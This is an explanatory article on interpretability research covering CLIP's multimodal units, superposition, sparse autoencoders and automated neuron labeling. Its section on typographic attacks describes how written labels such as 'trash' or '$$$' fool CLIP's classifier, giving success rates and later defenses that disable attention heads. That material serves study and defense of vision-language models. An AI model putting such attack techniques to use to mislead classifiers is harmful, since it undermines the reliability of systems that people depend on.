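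Some units respond to things whose names share only some letters. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues have not ruled out coincidence, but suspect that the overlap may begin with a superficial similarity, such as a few shared letters, and then spread to everything else associated with each word.

Goh et al. avoid the term "grandmother neuron" because the units also respond to associated things. They also hesitate to say "concept neuron" because it might encourage people to read too much into the units. They prefer to think of them as visual versions of the topics found in language models. In their view, a unit for a person responds to a landscape of associations, "with the person themself as simply the tallest peak".

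### People and places without a unit

CLIP has no dedicated unit for most of the people it can recognize. It represents them with combinations of units, often units for related things. For example, the Trump unit helps represent Pence. Trump was the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a unit in every CLIP model. Whether another person has a unit seems to depend partly on chance and partly on how often they appear in the training data and how strongly the public reacts to them.

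Goh and colleagues estimate that about 4% of CLIP's units respond mainly to a geographic region. Every model they examined has a unit for Australia, but some have none for the United Kingdom and seem to cover it with a unit for Europe. The Europe unit responds to the names of European cities, but the United States unit mostly does not respond to the names of American ones. Those activate units for smaller regions, such as the West Coast. An experimenter who tested the United States unit with "Los Angeles" might therefore conclude that its label is wrong.

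CLIP can often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, and sometimes the neighborhood. OpenAI found no San Francisco unit, and the concept did not break down into units such as "California" and "city". OpenAI suspects that the information lies in a direction across many units or in some more complicated arrangement. A search for selective units would have missed this ability.

Emotions are a middle case, because a few units can represent many of them. Goh and colleagues identified which image units contribute most to the similarity with captions such as "I feel jealous". Jealousy was roughly a success unit plus a grumpiness unit, and boredom was roughly a relaxation unit plus the same grumpiness unit.

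To check these combinations, they gave CLIP a blank image, raised the activation of the most important unit in each combination, and confirmed that the emotion word's score rose. Like the sentiment neuron test, this one changes a unit's activation directly, but it is easy to pass because the units are in the last convolutional layer, close to the output, and a blank image offers little evidence for any other emotion.

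### Three units per class

Goh and colleagues also trained a classifier to sort ImageNet photographs using as few of CLIP's units as possible. With about three units per class, the classifier included the correct class among its five best guesses for 56.4% of the photographs. Five random guesses among the 1,000 classes would include the correct one 0.5% of the time.

Few of these units match a single class. One bird unit counts as evidence for bald eagles, magpies and albatrosses, and a string instrument unit for violins, cellos and banjos. These groupings roughly resemble the hierarchy of categories that ImageNet's classes come from, although CLIP never received that hierarchy in training. The class selectivity index would give such units modest scores, as it does for the imaginary fur unit.

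As with the sentiment neuron, this shows only that a few units are enough to read out much of the information. CLIP may use many other units when it compares an image with captions.

### Typographic attacks

If CLIP's units respond to the word "spider" as they do to a picture of a spider, then writing a word on an object should change how CLIP classifies it. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, proposed testing this. Goh and colleagues stuck handwritten labels on household objects and found that the labels often changed the classification. They called the technique a typographic attack.

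To measure how often the attack works, they printed a short text at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and used a classifier trained on CLIP's activations. Without the text, the classifier labeled 74.2% of the photographs correctly. An attack counted as a success if it changed the classifier's top answer to the intended wrong class.

| Text added | Intended wrong class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
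|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| "$$$" | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

Goh and colleagues found "shark" by trying class names, but they found the other three by looking for units that were sensitive to text. One unit, for example, responds to piggy banks, to words such as "price" and "cheap", and to dollar signs. They used this to predict that dollar signs could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. A system that only matched written class names would not make this mistake, so the associations they saw in single units affect CLIP's behavior.

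The success rate does not measure how much of the effect passes through that one unit, because the text also changes the activations of other units. An experimenter could measure this by adding the dollar signs while holding the unit at its usual value.

Later researchers looked for the parts of CLIP that carry information about written words to its output. They used versions of CLIP whose image network is a transformer, whereas Goh and colleagues studied a convolutional network. The transformer cuts an image into patches and collects information from them in a summary called the class token. Many components called attention heads determine how much each patch contributes to this summary.

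In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the class token after each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, but information about the written word appeared suddenly in the second half of the network. A few attention heads there attended unusually strongly to the patches with text. Hufe and colleagues switched these heads off one after another, keeping each off only if doing so made the network more resistant to misleading text and hardly affected normal accuracy. They switched off at most 10.1% of the heads. When they instead varied how much these heads attended to the image, misleading text affected the network more as attention increased.

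Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found such heads without using class labels. They broke down each head's output into learned features and looked at the images that activated each feature. Images that activate an object feature look alike, while those that activate a lettering feature may share only similar words, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". The table shows object recognition accuracy, averaged over five CLIP models. RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT are collections of images with misleading text.

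| Heads switched off | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Those chosen by Hufe and colleagues | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Those chosen by Liu and colleagues | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| The same, but only when unusually active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |

The networks lose much of their sensitivity to written words but recognize objects almost as well as before. Konorski expected this kind of selective loss from damage to one of his gnostic fields. The loss also suggests that information about words and objects reaches the output along partly separate paths, although neither team tested whether those paths meet in a unit like the Spider-Man neuron.

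### Removing one unit from CLIP

Deleting a single unit from CLIP usually has little effect on the model's output. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) say this is because many units carry the same information and later layers compensate for a missing one. Suppose a unit normally adds 5 to the score for "snow", and later layers respond to its absence by adding 4. Deleting the unit then lowers the score by only 1.

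They therefore calculated what each unit contributes through the attention heads of later layers, which they call its second-order effect. Later layers cannot compensate when this contribution is removed at the output. In one layer of a transformer version of CLIP, replacing the activations of all units with their averages reduced ImageNet accuracy to 52.3%, while replacing only their second-order contributions with averages reduced it to 29.6%. The larger loss reflects how much the network normally relies on these units, including the part that later layers can compensate for when the activations themselves are replaced.

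The second-order effect of each unit was significant for fewer than 2% of images. Each unit's effects lay mostly along one direction in the space that images and captions share, so Gandelsman and colleagues could describe the unit as a weighted combination of words. The descriptions often combined unrelated things. One unit's words included "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet", and the images it affected most included both cars and boats. A unit can therefore have a significant effect on very few images and still not represent a single thing.

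Gandelsman and colleagues used these mixtures to predict CLIP's mistakes. For a pair of classes such as dogs and deer, they found the 100 units that did most to separate the two classes and the words those units associated with deer. They had a language model and an image generator produce pictures of dogs that included the things these words named, and discarded any pictures that showed deer. On average, CLIP classified 22.7 of 100 such pictures as deer, compared with 0.3 when they used random units. For four other pairs, CLIP misclassified 5 to 8 pictures in 100.

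Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, returned to the convolutional type of CLIP. In these models, the last layer's units pass through a set of attention heads on the way to the output, and each head can use the same unit differently. When they reduced each unit's contribution to a single direction, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. When they used one direction for each combination of a unit and a head, accuracy did not fall. One unit responded to butterflies in general, but its contribution through one head was largest for clothing with butterflies on it. Some combinations of a unit and a head still responded to unrelated images.

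The number of CLIP units that look interpretable also depends on which units researchers examine. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) scored units by how similar the images that activate them are, with 1 as the highest possible score. In a transformer version of CLIP, the best unit in each layer they examined scored 0.01. They also trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations using a few features at a time from a learned set. Even when this set had no more features than the layer had units, the best features scored between 0.57 and 0.86.

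These low scores do not contradict the 76% that Goh and colleagues reported. The low scores were calculated for entries in the running list of numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer, while the 76% came from a person looking for themes in the units of a convolutional layer.

### Multimodal units in other models

CLIP learned from images and text together, but multimodal units also occur in GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J connected to an image network trained without any text. The connection was a single layer of weights trained to produce captions. When the team translated this layer's outputs into words, they matched the images no better than random outputs did. The conversion from images to related words happened inside GPT-J, where, for example,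 one unit was active on images of horses and made words such as "horses" and "racing" more likely.

For each image, Schwettmann and colleagues ranked the units by their estimated effect on the first noun of the caption. Deleting the top 6,400, about 1.4% of the total, lowered that noun's probability by 80% on average, while deleting 6,400 random units from the same layers hardly changed it. A large drop is not surprising, because they picked the units for their effect on that noun. The test shows that a small share of units accounts for most of the effect, but not that any of them is needed for horses in general.

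A unit that responds to both pictures and words may respond to different things in each. To check for this in sparse autoencoder features, *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses a model to propose one description from a feature's images and another from its texts, and counts the feature as multimodal only if the two descriptions are similar enough.

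Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, looked for units that respond to the same concept in sound and text, in three models that answer questions about recordings. They played a model an angry voice and, separately, gave it sentences such as "The speaker feels angry". For each kind of input, they selected the units whose activation rose most compared with other emotions, then kept the units that appeared in both groups. Matching sounds and sentences shared significantly more units than mismatched ones in all nine combinations of model and task where they could test this.

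They then changed these units during a recording by an amount they had calculated from text alone. In Qwen2.5-Omni, this could make the model report a happy speaker for every silent recording, compared with 20% without the change and 45% with the best random group of units. Across the three models, the changes raised the intended answer significantly more than random groups did for 42 of 72 labels. These were 18 of 24 labels in Qwen2.5-Omni, 17 in Audio Flamingo 3 and only 7 in DeSTA2.5-Audio.

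Lin and colleagues also set the shared units to zero. In Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, performance always fell first on the task they had chosen the units for. In DeSTA2.5-Audio, this happened for only two of four tasks. That model also receives a written transcript of any speech, which may explain why it depends less on the shared units.

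## The unit that responds to cats and to cars

Unit 55 in layer 4e of the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. These have even less in common than Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which may all activate one CLIP unit because they share a few letters. *Feature Visualization* described unit 55 in 2017 and suggested that neurons are not necessarily the right pieces for understanding a network. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) later used it as an example of a polysemantic unit, which responds to several unrelated things, whereas a monosemantic unit responds to only one.

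### Looking for a shared cause

An obvious objection is that the unit might have a single meaning. Cats and cars seen from the front both have two bright round shapes side by side, and the unit might detect that pattern.

Olah and colleagues reject the idea that unit 4e:55 detects pairs of round spots, based on the images that activation maximization produces for it. The method adds only what raises the unit's activation, so a unit for pairs of round spots should produce images of them. The images for 4e:55 instead show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Whiskers would not help to detect a car, and legs have no pair of round spots.

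The published evidence for 4e:55 is good but incomplete, and consists mainly of computed images and photographs. The separate images come from the search that rewards variety, which *Feature Visualization* warns can add unrelated details, such as eyes. Olah and colleagues tested the curve detectors, another family of units in InceptionV1, much more thoroughly. They drew synthetic curves at many angles, and rotated photographs until one detector stopped responding and the next one started. They also read the detectors' weights, checked that later units use them to build circles and spirals, and set the weights of a replacement by hand. Even then, they did not rule out that something rare also excites a curve detector.

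### From "responds to" to "means"

Whether a unit is polysemantic depends on which inputs count as unrelated. InceptionV1 has a unit that responds to dogs' heads facing left or right, which look different but belong to one concept. Earlier layers detect the two orientations separately, with each pathway inhibiting the other, and the unit combines the two pathways.

A unit can also respond to many things because they resemble the one it stands for. *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* (Bowers, 2017) describes a model of reading with one unit for each of about 30,000 words. The unit for "dog" responds most strongly to "dog", but also somewhat to "log", "fog" and "jog". When the model identifies words correctly, a typical unit responds to about 50 of them. So the estimate that a cell in the human medial temporal lobe responds to 50 to 150 things does not by itself rule out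 dedicated cells. But a dedicated unit should have one peak with weaker responses around it, whereas 4e:55 has separate peaks for cats and cars.

An observer can't conclude from such a unit's activity that a cat is present. Other tests are ambiguous too, since deleting the unit may damage the network's recognition of both cats and cars, and raising its activation may push the output toward either. Connections are also harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

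### Three features in two units

InceptionV1 mixes cars with animals in some units even though it can distinguish them. Layer 4c has a unit that detects cars by the presence of windows above wheels. The next layer has no equally selective car unit and instead spreads the car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs.

Olah and colleagues call this superposition. They suggest that it frees units for more important uses, and that later layers can still recover the dog signal as long as cars and dogs do not appear together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks do learn to store information this way, and worked out when it is beneficial.

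They gave a network a list of n features, which are properties of an imaginary input. Each feature is absent (0) with probability S and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network must squeeze the list into m units, with m smaller than n, and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of features, h holds the activations of the m units, and x′ is the reconstruction. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature, and b holds a constant for each feature. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x′, with a greater weight on more important features.

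Suppose there are three features and two units. The network can give the features directions 120 degrees apart:

- Feature 1 has the direction (1, 0).
- Feature 2 has the direction (−0.5, 0.87).
- Feature 3 has the direction (−0.5, −0.87).

If only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, the two units have activations of 1 and 0. To reconstruct a feature, the network multiplies the activations by that feature's direction and adds the products. This gives 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the others. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the reconstruction is exactly 1, 0, 0.

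If features 1 and 2 are both present, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87. The readings for the three features are then 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the network outputs features 1 and 2 at half strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel and both units are at zero, just as they are when no feature is present.

The scheme therefore works well only if features rarely coincide. The table compares it with giving each unit one feature and dropping the third, for which the network always outputs the average value. The calculation assumes that the features are independent, equally important and always either 0 or 1. The error is the sum of squared differences over the three features, averaged over all inputs.

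| How often each feature is present | Two or more features coincide | Error with three shared directions | Error with two dedicated units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.017 | 0.090 |
| 33% | 26% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.56 | 0.25 |

Sharing reduces the error about 65-fold when each feature is present on 1% of inputs, but more than doubles it when each is present on 50%. The two schemes have equal error when each feature is present on a third of inputs.

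The ReLU is essential to this. When exactly one feature is present, with a value of 1, Elhage and colleagues write the loss as

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and Iᵢ is its importance. The left-hand sum is the cost of representing features badly. The right-hand sum is interference, the cost of one feature looking like another. In the triangle, the product Wⱼ·Wᵢ is −0.5 for every pair, so the ReLU removes the interference entirely. Without the ReLU, each pair would add 0.25 per unit of importance, and Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has units.

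The network arranged five features in two units as a pentagon when each feature was present 10% of the time. Neighboring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so one feature produces a false reading of about 0.31 for each of its neighbors. The network learned negative constants that push these small readings below zero. Layers with many units have room for far more directions that are almost at right angles, because the number of such directions can grow exponentially with the number of units.

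Which features share units also depends on which ones occur together. When Elhage and colleagues arranged for two features never to appear in the same input, the network tended to give them opposite directions. Features that always appeared together got directions at right angles when there was room. Cats and car fronts presumably share a unit because few photographs contain both. Separately trained networks may therefore combine the same unrelated things, so finding a similar unit in several networks does not prove that it has one meaning.

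### When a feature gets its own unit

In the triangle, neither unit stands for anything in particular. If the researcher rotates all three directions by the same angle, the activations of both units change but every reading stays the same. Elhage and colleagues call this a representation without a privileged basis. Single units are special only if something in the network treats them differently from other directions.

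An activation function applied to each unit separately gives training a reason to line up features with units, because its effect depends on where the axes are. Suppose two units are at 1 and −1. A ReLU changes them to 1 and 0. If a researcher first rotates the same point by 45 degrees, the units are at 1.41 and 0, and the ReLU changes nothing. This fits the finding of Bau and colleagues that rotating a layer's axes leaves far fewer units that match a concept. A transformer applies no such function to the running list of numbers it passes from layer to layer, so there is less reason to expect readable units there.

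A privileged basis makes dedicated units more likely but does not guarantee them. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the five units of a small network with ten features, made the features unequally important, and varied how often they were present. For each setting, they trained 1,000 networks and looked at the one with the lowest loss.

| How often each feature is present | Features represented | Units with one feature | Units with several features |
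|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 20% to 50% | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 15% | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 12% | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| 5% to 8% | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| 4% or less | 10 | 0 | 5 |

A feature is most likely to get its own unit if it is important and common. When the features are rarest, each of the ten corresponds to one of the ten possible pairs of units. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that small networks represent frequent features better, and that weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights, changes how much superposition the networks use.

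Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 units. The networks did this in superposition, so units can be shared for calculation as well as storage. Many of the shared units had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others. Nearly all of such a unit's strongest activations come from its main feature, so a researcher who looked only at its top examples would call it monosemantic, even though its weaker activations come from a mixture of features.

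Some units stored two features unequally. Suppose a unit receives feature A with a weight of 2 and feature B with a weight of 0.5, and the network reads A back with a weight of 0.5 and B with a weight of 2. When B has the value 1, the unit is at 0.5, so the reading for B is correct and the false reading for A is only 0.25. When A has the value 1, the unit is at 2, and the false reading for B is 4. The networks used another unit to push this false reading below zero, where the ReLU sets it to zero. Deleting the suppressing unit would produce false signals of B, even though that unit responds to A.

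### Polysemantic units without superposition

The toy networks show that superposition can produce units like 4e:55, but not that it produced this one. Elhage and colleagues argue that their theory fits observations of larger networks. In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic units rises with depth, and features in later layers, such as a floppy ear, are rarer than edges. But Elhage and colleagues are unsure how much else about the toy networks carries over.

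Units can also be polysemantic without superposition. The lamp and bed units from the earlier rotation example become polysemantic when a researcher rotates the axes, although there are only two features in two units and their directions stay at right angles. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) reports polysemantic units in trained networks with fewer features than units. It argues that training is likely to end in a solution with overlapping groups of units because there are many more such solutions than ones with separate groups.

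*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, concludes that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to polysemantic units in a trained model. This matters because a larger network might give more features their own units if the cause is a shortage of space, but not necessarily if it is the path that training took.

Polysemantic units are common. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which neurons in a small language model responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns.

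### The superposition catastrophe

Psychologists had been using "superposition" for a different problem, the superposition catastrophe, in which patterns blend when a dense code has to represent two things at once. The triangle has a small version of this problem, since all three features active together look the same as none.

Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014), in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, proposed that the catastrophe explains why the brain has selective cells. They based this on the recurrent networks described earlier, which developed dedicated units only when they had to remember several words at once. Some of these units stood for whole words, such as one of 200 hidden units that responded selectively to "cot". The networks developed more dedicated units when they had to hold more words.

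The follow-up *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2015) separated the effect of holding several words at once from the effect of vocabulary size. Each word combined one of ten beginnings, ten middles and ten ends, giving 1,000 possible words. The researchers trained networks on 30 or 300 of these words, either singly or in lists of up to nine, and then tested them on words they had never seen.

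| Training | Vocabulary | Recall of new words | Letter-selective units out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 30 | 81% | None |
| One word at a time | 300 | 100% | None |
| Lists | 30 | Very poor | None |
| Lists | 300 | Excellent | 33 |

A unit's selectivity score for a letter is its lowest activation for any word with the letter minus its highest activation for any word without it. This measure is much stricter than the class selectivity index, because one exception on either side lowers the score. The table shows how many units scored above 0.1 or below −0.1.

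Bowers and colleagues explain the difference between the two list-trained networks by how well each can guess. With 30 words, a network can resolve a blend by choosing the familiar words that fit it best, which works for lists of known words but prevents it from recalling new ones. With 300 words, too many combinations fit, so the network needs separate codes for letters, which also work for new words. This result challenges the view of Hinton and colleagues that distributed patterns are what allow networks to generalize, though only for tasks that involve several items at once.

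Deleting the selective units one at a time made the network fail, on average, on 25% of the words that contained the unit's letter and on almost none of the others. The effect varied widely between units. Deleting a unit with a selectivity of 0.42 for "i" made the network fail on every word with an "i", while deleting another "i" unit, with a selectivity of 0.99, had no effect. Other "i" units may have made up for its loss, but the only selective unit for "x" was also dispensable.

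Whether superposition leads to dedicated units, as Bowers found, or shared ones, as Elhage found, depends on how often items occur together. Elhage's networks shared units among features that were rarely present together and gave features separate units when they often were. Bowers's lists required the network to hold several words at once on most trials, so letters constantly occurred together. This matches the bottom row of the triangle table, where dedicated units have the smaller error. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about brains, noting that a very dense code makes most sense when items never occur together.

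In *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?*, Vankov and Bowers (2017) trained simpler networks on one item at a time. They tried 36 combinations of network size, training set size and input density, with random patterns as inputs, and found no dedicated units. A network that learned to map many photographs of each person to the same output did develop units for particular faces. They say they do not yet know exactly which conditions produce such units, but that how often items appear together cannot be the whole explanation, because the network saw one face at a time.

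### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists also find cells that respond to several things, especially in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps with planning and short-term memory. Rigotti and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analyzed recordings from monkeys that had to remember a sequence of two pictures. Many cells responded to combinations, such as a certain picture only when it appeared in a certain position or task. Rigotti and colleagues argued that this property, called mixed selectivity, is useful.

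Suppose a monkey sees picture A or picture B in one of two tasks. Let *a* be 1 for picture A and 0 for picture B, and let *t* be 1 in one task and 0 in the other. The monkey should press a button when exactly one of *a* and *t* is 1. A cell that fires when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold cannot make this decision if its only inputs are a cell that signals *a* and a cell that signals *t*. Adding a cell that signals *a* + *t* does not help, because its response is already a weighted sum of the other two. The decision becomes possible with a cell *m* that fires only when *a* and *t* are both 1, because *a* + *t* − 2*m* is 1 when the monkey should press and 0 when it should not.

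Because the response of *m* is not a sum of the other cells' responses, it adds a dimension to the population's activity. A weighted sum and a threshold can make 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no decisions about the four situations using *a* and *t* alone, and all 16 when *m* is included. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* notes that the number of possible decisions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Rigotti and colleagues also found that the dimensionality of the monkeys' prefrontal activity was lower on trials where the animals made mistakes.

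This supports what neuroscientists call the population view, in which the pattern across many cells carries the information and the label of any one cell matters much less. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, cells do not fall into neat categories because the mixture of variables varies from cell to cell. However, *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports that some prefrontal cells in monkeys respond only to a number or only to a decision, while others respond to combinations.

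He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) treat mixed selectivity and polysemanticity as one topic shared by neuroscience and AI interpretability. The two look similar in recordings but can serve opposite purposes. Superposition represents many features in few dimensions, with some interference, whereas mixed selectivity spreads a few variables over more dimensions so that later cells can combine them easily. A cell that responds to "picture A in task 1" also has a clear meaning once the experimenter varies both the picture and the task, but no known variable would similarly explain why a unit responds to both cats and car fronts.

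### Networks with readable units

Elhage and colleagues list three ways to deal with superposition: train networks without it, find the hidden features in ordinary networks after training, or combine the two. In their toy networks, a penalty on the units' total activation easily removes superposition, but the networks then make more errors.

They tried a gentler version on language models in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022). Their new activation function lets strongly active units suppress weaker ones, which discourages the network from spreading a feature over many units. The share of units that people could readily interpret rose from 35% to 60%. To maintain performance, they had to add a step that rescales the layer's output, and they found signs that this step let the network pass on features that did not appear in the readable units.

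In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to simplify the connections instead. They trained small language models in which nearly all weights are zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. Many of the remaining units matched simple concepts, and the team could trace how a few of them perform a task together. But sparser models were less capable at a given size, and larger ones were hard to keep interpretable. The method therefore produces models for people to study, but has not yet replaced ordinary training.

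Researchers have tried to separate the different meanings of units in existing networks. *PURE* (2024) does this for image models by identifying which earlier units are responsible for each of a unit's responses. For language models, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits a neuron's activations into separate meanings and describes each one. These descriptions predict the neuron's activations better than a single description does. Both methods still try to explain individual neurons, while the most widely used approach does not.

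### From units to learned features

That approach is the sparse autoencoder, which Pach and colleagues applied to CLIP. Its basic form uses a long list of learned features and computes

f = ReLU(Ea + e)

a′ = Df + d

where *a* holds the layer's activations, *f* the features' strengths and *a′* the reconstruction. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts E, D, e and d to minimize

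‖a − a′‖² + λ Σ f

The left-hand term rewards accurate reconstruction. The right-hand term, weighted by λ, penalizes the total strength of the features, so the network uses few of them. With enough examples from the triangle, such a network should find three directions in the activations of two units.

Researchers at Anthropic tested the method on a very small language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They rewrote the activations of 512 neurons as combinations of about 4,000 features. Without knowing which were which, one of the researchers rated how interpretable features and neurons were on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not even guess what it stood for, and the median feature scored 12. Ratings from one member of the team are weak evidence, but the gap is very large.

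Researchers now apply much of the idea of one unit for one concept to these learned features. Features were tied to single neurons from the start, because Elhage and colleagues tentatively define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Under this definition, every feature would have its own neuron in a larger network that nobody has built. Researchers also label learned features much as they label neurons, often from the inputs that activate them most, so the problems with weak activations and misleading top examples remain.

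Learned features also introduce a new problem because they depend on how the autoencoder was trained, whereas neurons are part of the network itself. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 131,000 features for one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features matched between runs. The others may still describe something real, but a researcher cannot assume that a feature found in one run will appear in the next.

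Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that small autoencoders miss information that larger ones capture, but that larger ones also contain features that break down into simpler ones. An "Einstein" feature, for example, breaks down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

The training penalty helps to explain this. In the triangle, features 1 and 2 together produce activations of 0.5 and 0.87. An autoencoder can represent these activations as two features at strength 1, with a total penalty of 2, or as one combined feature at strength 1, with a penalty of 1. If the pair occurs often and the autoencoder's list has a free place, the lower penalty leads it to learn the combination as a fourth feature, although there were only three.

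*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, points out that methods like this can find interpretable features in networks that have no superposition. Finding interpretable features is therefore weak evidence about how the network stores information.

Even very long lists of features are incomplete. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first released in 2024, describes an autoencoder with 34 million features for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

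## GPT-2's neurons described by GPT-4

In 2021 a team at Google found that the text that most activates a neuron can suggest different labels depending on the dataset the text comes from. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2 based on the text that most activated it, then tested how well each label predicted the neuron's activations.

### One neuron, three patterns

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that represents a sentence as a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and read the ten sentences that gave it the highest values. For neuron 221, the top sentences among 164,246 Quora questions asked about the meaning of a song by an artist such as Eric Clapton or Johnny Cash. Among 58,645 Wikipedia sentences, the top ones began with a date and reported an event, such as an air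 battle in September 1940. Among about 198,000 sentences from novels, the top ones described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

Other neurons behaved the same way. Two annotators looked at 25 sets of top sentences from randomly chosen neurons, and both found a pattern in 80% of them, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. But the neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across four collections, and random mixtures of neurons produced patterns just as often as single neurons did.

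Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for this. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's space, distinct enough that a simple classifier can tell the collections apart. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbors with a shared topic. And people find patterns too easily. One annotator reported an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

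A map shows how the geometry misleads. A list of the easternmost towns in England would contain towns on the coast, and the same list for Austria would contain towns near the borders with Hungary and Slovakia. Someone who saw only the English list might conclude that "east" means "by the sea". Each list has a clear theme, but the theme comes from what happens to lie at that country's eastern edge.

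Within a single collection, a common word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose in 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four collections, though that is still far more than chance would produce. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

### Describing, simulating and scoring

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the labeling of neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in total. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) describe the four-step procedure in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*.

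1. Run 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) through GPT-2 and record each neuron's activation on every token.
2. Give GPT-4 the five excerpts that activate a neuron most, with the activation beside each token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give the description to a simulator, also GPT-4, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token of excerpts that played no part in writing the description.
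4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is the description's score, and 1 is a perfect match.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* quotes one of the descriptions: "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

OpenAI reported in its announcement that over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly and most of the well-explained neurons are not very interesting. The high-scoring neurons make up about 0.6% of all neurons by a later count, and the 1,000 best are mostly in early layers. When Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure on randomly chosen neurons, with a weaker model as the simulator, the average score was 0.12. They also gave GPT-4 the same excerpts in simpler formats, which made no significant difference, so the layout of the prompt does not explain the low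 scores.

Scores were lower in deeper layers and fell sharply as the subject model grew. OpenAI suggests that the two declines may be related, because later layers may be harder to explain. A more capable explainer raised the average score, but GPT-4's descriptions were still worse than human-written ones.

The correlation is a substitute for a more demanding test. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain that Bills and colleagues also tried replacing a neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 was running. They measured how far this shifted GPT-2's predictions of the next token, and compared the shift with the one caused by fixing the neuron at its average:

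score = 1 − (shift with simulated activations) / (shift with the average)

If fixing the neuron at its average shifts the predictions by 0.04 and replacing its activations with the simulated ones shifts them by 0.01, the score is 0.75. This test gives more weight to errors that affect the model's output. Running it on every neuron would have taken too much compute, but Bills and colleagues found that the correlation was a reasonable stand-in.

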